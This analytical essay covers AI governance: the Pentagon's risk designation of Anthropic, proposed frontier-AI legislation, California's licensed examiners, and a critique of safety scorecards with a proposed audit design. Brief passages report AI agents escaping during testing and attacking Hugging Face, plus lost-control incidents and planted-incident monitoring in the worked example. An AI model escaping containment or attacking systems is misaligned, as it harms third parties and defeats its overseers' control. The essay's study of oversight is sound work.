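On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the two designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found it both invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional act of retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law did not require malice because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing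 a contract term, not for its opinions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

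The government has a strong argument for refusing to buy on a supplier's terms, because elected officials answer for how a country fights and an army shouldn't have to accept a supplier's conditions. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by choosing another model. The designation also restricted what other companies could use in their defence work, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Other developers will have noticed how much business a company can lose by keeping a limit that the government dislikes.

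Anthropic's refusal is therefore some of the best evidence that a frontier developer will keep to its purpose at great expense, though the net cost is unclear because refusing may have gained it some customers and recruits. The ruling also has consequences for models that refuse instructions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the court's reasoning could apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and an administration that planned to abuse its power could describe that safeguard as a supply-chain risk.

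### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

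Sacks's charge has a respectable basis in economics. Established companies sometimes welcome rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay it, but a start-up might have to close. This is less of a worry at the frontier, where training a model already costs more than most start-ups could raise.

The waiting period could help Anthropic in another way. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both must wait 90 days. The gap stays at three months, and Anthropic no longer has to hurry to keep it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a secure lead lets a developer be careful, so the same rule could protect the public and Anthropic's profits. If a rival abroad did not have to wait, Anthropic would lose part of its lead.

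Amodei's stake in the plan is a reason to examine its details, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad. An official with no stake might choose a different threshold for a "much stronger" model, or stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Sacks isn't neutral either, since he needed ethics waivers to work on AI policy at the White House while holding investments in the industry.

The plan would serve the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, as the government of the day understands that interest. Congress and the courts would have to correct the agency that ran it. The Pentagon dispute shows that an administration with the power to block training could use that power against a company it disliked. The law should at least require the agency to give written reasons and apply the same published thresholds to every developer, and should let developers appeal quickly to a judge.

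### Licensed private overseers

California is trying to solve the expertise problem by licensing private examiners. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

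On 18 November a panel of four experts recommended going much further. One member, Gillian Hadfield, had proposed licensed private regulators with Jack Clark in 2019. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel wants the state to set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke an examiner's licence, and that the panel asked the state to consider assigning examiners to companies. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident.

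Assigning examiners is the most valuable of these ideas, given how much auditors in Gujarat improved once factories no longer chose and paid them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs. Under the panel's scheme, examiners would work to standards set by the state, which could correct them by revoking their licences. But the state would need staff with enough expertise to recognise a bad examination. If it relied on the examiners for that too, it would depend on them instead of on the developers.

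Oversight may also come too late. Stan reports that California was to certify examiners by 2028, when AI agents may already be building their own successors. Newsom has ordered agencies to move faster, but the new recommendations still need legislation.

The panel also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI, and order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model. An emergency shutdown can't wait for a trial, but it could do great damage if officials misused the power or made a mistake, because hospitals and other businesses increasingly depend on these models. A sensible compromise would be for any shutdown order to expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

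### Public ownership

A government that owned the developer would not have to bargain for access to it. Public ownership would also remove shareholders' demand for profit and the shares that give staff a reason to hurry. But the developer would serve the government's purposes, which include winning wars and elections as well as protecting the public. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company would presumably not have had the limits on surveillance that it defended.

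The United States has tried combining ownership and oversight before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to make nuclear weapons, and the commission later both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Critics came to think that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency. Public bodies also face schedule pressure, even though they have no shareholders. NASA's managers, for example, launched Columbia with a known problem.

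Voters and legislators could in principle correct a publicly owned AI developer, but they would struggle to if its work were secret, as military AI work would be. Staff who objected could not easily take their skills to a competitor, and those who told the press could go to prison. A public developer would therefore need an outside inspector with access to secret work and the right to report to the legislature.

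A more modest option is for governments to own some of the computers. The California panel recommended paying for CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. Universities and state examiners could use such a service to check companies' claims independently, without asking the companies for computing power. Mistakes in running it would do little harm.

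### A joint international laboratory

Ownership by one government would do little to reassure other countries, and might make them race harder. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only a single international laboratory be allowed to build the most advanced AI, with its member countries sharing the benefits. In the race model, this laboratory would have no reason to cut precautions because it would have no rival to beat.

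Members of such an AI laboratory would fight over who controlled its models and who could see how they worked. Supporters often compare the laboratory to CERN, the European centre for particle physics, where each member state has one vote and researchers publish their results. That comparison is too optimistic, because CERN's discoveries give no country power over another.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. The United States proposed that an international authority should own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, and that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. A country behind in AI would have a similar reason to distrust an offer from the leading country, which would itself have little reason to hand over its models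 first.

An international laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on AI development would have whatever purpose its members could agree on, which is likely to be vague. The laboratory would also be unusually hard to correct. People who think a developer is reckless can now leave for a rival, evaluators can compare one company with another, and a government that regulates badly can learn from its neighbours. A monopoly would remove those checks, and the members might be unable to agree on a remedy even when they all saw the problem. A treaty could reduce this danger by giving a separate inspectorate the power to halt a training run, and by letting a minority of members keep the halt in place until the laboratory had answered their objections.

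## Measuring whether a developer keeps to its purpose

Nobody outside a developer can observe the shortfall of its decisions. To calculate it, they would have to know which options the company rejected and how well those options would have served its stated purpose. Companies seldom disclose rejected options, such as a proposal to delay a launch by six weeks.

Outsiders also can't judge a developer by counting disasters, because the worst harms are rare and a clean record proves little, as with the space shuttle. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless should put the chance that it is careful at only 54%.

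Evaluators therefore use proxy measures, which they can observe and score in place of the quality that matters. Most fall into four groups.

| What evaluators score | Example | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company has published a safety framework with clear thresholds | Whether staff follow it |
| Processes | Outsiders test each model before release | Whether a bad result changes anything |
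| Kept promises | The company published a report by the date it had promised | Whether the promise cost anything to keep |
| Conduct when the purpose is costly | The company gave up a contract or cancelled a launch | Whether it also had selfish reasons |

The best evidence that a developer keeps to its purpose is conduct that loses it money, because a company that only wants to look good will usually stop once the losses start. Such conduct is also the hardest evidence to score. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a single decision under unusual pressure, and nobody knows what Google or Meta would have done in its place. Published scores rely mostly on documents and processes.

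### The AI Safety Index

The best-known score is the AI Safety Index, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered, and collected public documents up to 3 June. The edition therefore doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's release of Astra or the October dismissals.

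Seven reviewers, six of them academics, graded the companies from A+ to F in six domains. Reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Governance grade | Answered the survey |
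|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, so the grade is a narrower measure of organisational alignment than its name suggests. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. It is the only one that covers who controls a company, including the roles of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, it would make up about 4% of the overall score (a quarter of a sixth).

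The overall scores also need some care, because Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is higher than 2.55, the average of its domain grades. On the institute's scale, those grades are C+ (2.3) for risk assessment, B- (2.7) for current harms, B- (2.7) for safety frameworks, D+ (1.3) for existential safety, B (3.0) for governance and B+ (3.3) for information sharing.

Rounding probably explains the difference. The institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, since it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (worth 2.3) rather than a B- (worth 2.7). A domain grade of B- could therefore stand for anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0. All nine published scores are 0.06 to 0.31 higher than the companies' letter grades imply, as they would be if the institute consistently rounded down.

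The institute says it used a plain average of the domains, but readers can't confirm this from the letter grades. If existential safety counted double, Anthropic's grades would average 2.37. Because of rounding, the true figure could be as high as 2.73, so a score of 2.66 would fit that weighting too.

They also can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, one who gave a C and three who gave an F.

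A small change in score can look important when it changes the grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score from the Future of Life Institute fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28. (The grade is a C in the July report's table but still a C+ in its text.) Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the indicators change. The Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used 42 indicators and gave OpenAI 1.32, so OpenAI has probably improved since then, but the scores don't show exactly how much.

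### Three other scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about the data and computing power behind their main model, the model itself, and the effects of its use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

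The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Transparency helps outsiders judge a company, but it is a weak proxy for keeping to a purpose, because a developer could describe its training data and energy use in full and still launch a dangerous model too early.

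*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% (25 of the 30), Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple, which signed a year later than most, scored 13%.

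Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 got nothing for this commitment. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. The individual scores it reports fit 17%.)

A company could score zero in this study without breaking its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and publishing details of security measures could help thieves. Points can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because their models don't produce any. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but they would have done this anyway to attract customers, and keeping a promise is informative mainly when a company would prefer not to.

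*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Frameworks lost marks for phrases like "may consider". Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and no company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

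These grades cover only the documents. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They graded an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause. They also disclose that their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

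### Do the rankings agree?

Only four of the companies discussed here appear in all four scorecards.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks | Transparency | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the other three rankings matches the AI Safety Index except that two adjacent companies have swapped places. If the rankings were random and independent, all three would match this closely about once in 216 times. Some of the swaps mean little, since Meta beat Google by only one percentage point on safety frameworks.

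But the scorecards are not independent. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its own ratings, and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the transparency index and the White House study. All four scorecards also rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic publishes more about safety than Meta does, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic keeps to its purpose better.

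Other companies' ratings are less consistent. DeepSeek fails the AI Safety Index, but Wan and colleagues put it in the same middle group for transparency as Anthropic and OpenAI. IBM was far ahead of every other company on transparency but exactly average on the White House commitments.

### How much depends on the reviewers

Two people who read the same evidence can score a company differently. In the White House study, two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the disputed cases by discussion. If each researcher answered yes about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so 76% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is less impressive than it sounds when Wang and colleagues call it substantial agreement.

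Stelling and colleagues also resolved their disagreements by discussion. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, so readers who disagree with a score can see where their reasoning differs. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, meet to discuss their reasons, and can then change their grades. If the organisers published both rounds of grades anonymously, readers could see which disagreements disappeared once everyone had noticed the same evidence and which came from different values.

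Values play a part in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns. One of them, David Krueger, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the index's web page. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could think such a ban unwise and still keep to its own purpose.

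These views should matter most in the existential safety domain, so one test of their influence is to leave that domain out. Going by the published letter grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would still take the first four places in the same order, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would still take the last three. The reviewers' alarm seems to lower the grades more than it changes the ranking. Their opinions could still influence the other domains, though, and a panel that included some sceptics would be more convincing.

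Conduct that requires a developer to give something up is especially hard to score without taking sides. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but credited it with firm limits on domestic surveillance. Two reviewers could agree on every fact of the Pentagon dispute and still judge it differently. One who thinks an AI company should do no military work will regard it as a late and partial retreat from a mistake, while another will regard it as the largest sacrifice any developer has made.

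### Scoring well without changing much

The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Companies appear to respond. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the December 2025 survey for the first time. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies.

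But pressure to improve a score also encourages companies to game it, as Goodhart's law predicts. The five companies that answered the summer 2026 survey took the top five places. Companies with good practices may have more to report, but answering also earns credit directly and lets a company supply favourable evidence that nobody else has. Wan and colleagues similarly found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find themselves.

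The Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation to DeepSeek and Mistral is to publish a safety framework. Either company could write one in a week by copying the best passages from other developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework with the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, compared with Anthropic's 34%. It would get that score even if the company never used it.

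Even copied promises would have some value in California, where SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks enforceable. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, even though promising more raises their scores on the scorecards. Larger penalties would make high scores for documents more meaningful, because companies would think harder before making promises they didn't intend to keep.

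Detailed documents can also hide a serious retreat. Anthropic received the highest grade of any company for its safety framework, even though one reviewer thought that its retreat on that framework, especially on the promise to pause, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the AI Safety Index, says the method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It told Axios that customers can build whatever safety controls they need, and that "independently scrutinized models" are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral also says it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*.

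This is partly fair, because some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards, assume that the company keeps control of the model. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, and all three scored higher. A company that releases open weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy or answer a questionnaire. Mistral also promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so. It was also in the bottom group of the transparency index, alongside xAI and Midjourney, even though its approach should be an advantage on openness.

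*'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a broader complaint from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, that the American debate about AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' negligence. He has a point, because two months earlier the company ranked second in the index had let its agents attack Hugging Face. The index grades precautions, but the danger a company poses also depends on how capable its models are. A developer with an F and a mediocre model could be less dangerous than one with a C and the best model in the world. This doesn't excuse Mistral's lack of a framework, but it is a good reason not to read the grades as a ranking of danger.

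Chinese developers could also object that they publish fewer voluntary promises partly because Chinese law and official standards already govern much of what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this and gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. The objection is weak for catastrophic risks because, according to the same summary, China has no binding national rules that explicitly address them.

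### A better design

Better scores would be based less on documents and more on whether companies keep their promises and what they decide when they have something to lose. Evaluators would also check each company's account against evidence the company doesn't control.

A developer could register its promises with an outside body at the start of each year. Each promise would have a deadline, a test of whether the company had kept it, and an estimate of what keeping it would cost. The company could add amendments later but not edit the original. Medicine offers some evidence that registering goals in advance helps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart disease treatments that a US government institute had funded. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit. After that, only 2 of 25 did. Other things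 changed too, but people seem to report success more often when they can choose the target afterwards. Anthropic's scaling policy now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where dated promises would fit naturally.

The developer would also keep a log of decisions in which its purpose conflicted with its profits. Before anyone knew how a decision would turn out, staff would write down the options, how much each would benefit the company and how well it would serve the purpose, who objected, and what the company chose. This would give auditors a record of the options the company rejected, which outsiders now lack.

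Lawyers will probably object to the idea, because an honest log would help anyone suing the company. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Legislators could likewise protect honest log entries from lawsuits and punish omissions.

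Anonymous staff surveys would help check both the promises and the log. Someone outside the company should run them, or at least see the raw answers. When Anthropic cited a survey of its own staff as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace entry-level researchers, the evaluator METR noticed that one respondent had never directly answered a key question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assumes that Anthropic will correct its report. Surveys work best with questions of fact, such as whether a required test was skipped, because staff who own shares may give flattering answers to questions of opinion.

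Finally, evaluators should check whether their scores predict failures. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but smaller failures, such as OpenAI's losses of control over agents during testing, are common enough. However, a company with good monitoring will find and report more incidents than a careless one. Examiners could correct for this by planting harmless incidents and counting how many the company notices.

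### A worked example

Fenwick, an invented developer, registers ten promises in January and has kept eight by December. Seven of them, such as a promise to publish a report, required almost no sacrifice, and it kept all seven. Keeping any of the other three meant delaying a launch or losing a contract, and it kept only one of those.

Fenwick's log lists 12 decisions in which purpose and profit diverged, and Fenwick chose purpose in 7 of them. An auditor picks 60 major decisions at random from the company's minutes and budgets. Purpose and profit diverged in 10 of these, but only 6 of the 10 are in the log. The log seems to contain about 60% of such decisions, which would mean there were about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6). Fenwick chose profit in all four of the missing decisions the auditor found. If it did the same in every other missing decision, it chose purpose in 7 of about 20 decisions, compared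 with 7 of 12 in the log.

The survey asks 900 employees whether they saw anyone skip a required safety test that year. Each employee first tosses a coin in secret. Anyone who gets heads answers yes regardless, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. This protects employees because no one can infer much from a single yes, which may only mean the coin landed heads. Suppose 558 people answer yes. About 450 of them did so because they got heads, so the other 108 or so got tails and had seen a skipped test. That is about 24% of everyone who got tails. Many of them may have seen the same test, so the figure can't show how many tests staff skipped. But Fenwick's own records show no skipped tests, so the examiners would know to investigate the discrepancy next.

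Fenwick also reports that it lost control of its agents 60 times. Its monitors caught 30 of the 40 incidents that examiners had planted, so they probably missed a quarter of the real ones too, which would put the true number at about 80. A rival reports 10 incidents, but its monitors caught only 5 of its 40 planted ones, which also suggests a true number of about 80. The reported figures alone would make the rival look six times safer.

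| | Fenwick's own figure | After an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 8 of 10 | 1 of the 3 that were costly |
| Decisions in which purpose won | 7 of 12 | About 7 of 20 |
| Required tests skipped | None | About 24% of staff saw at least one |
| Times it lost control of agents | 60 | About 80 |

Evaluators should publish these figures separately. A single grade would let Fenwick offset a broken promise by reporting more incidents, and readers would again argue about how to weight the figures.

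Fenwick could still manipulate these measures. After a bad year it might register only promises that are easy to keep, so the outside body should require some promises on fixed subjects, such as how much computing power safety teams will get. Managers might also avoid writing down the alternatives they considered, which would hide conflicts between purpose and profit. Interviews with staff would reveal some of these omissions. The planted incidents would need to closely resemble real ones, or Fenwick's monitors might learn to recognise them.

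Learning which measures predict incidents would take several years, because there are only about nine companies to compare and one bad accident could distort the result. Evaluators can start now by using each edition to predict which companies will have the most incidents before the next one, relative to how much people use their models. The first test would have been awkward for the AI Safety Index, which named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Reviewers had praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing, but the attack came from agents that escaped during a test, so in future editions they might also assess how well companies contain the models they are testing.
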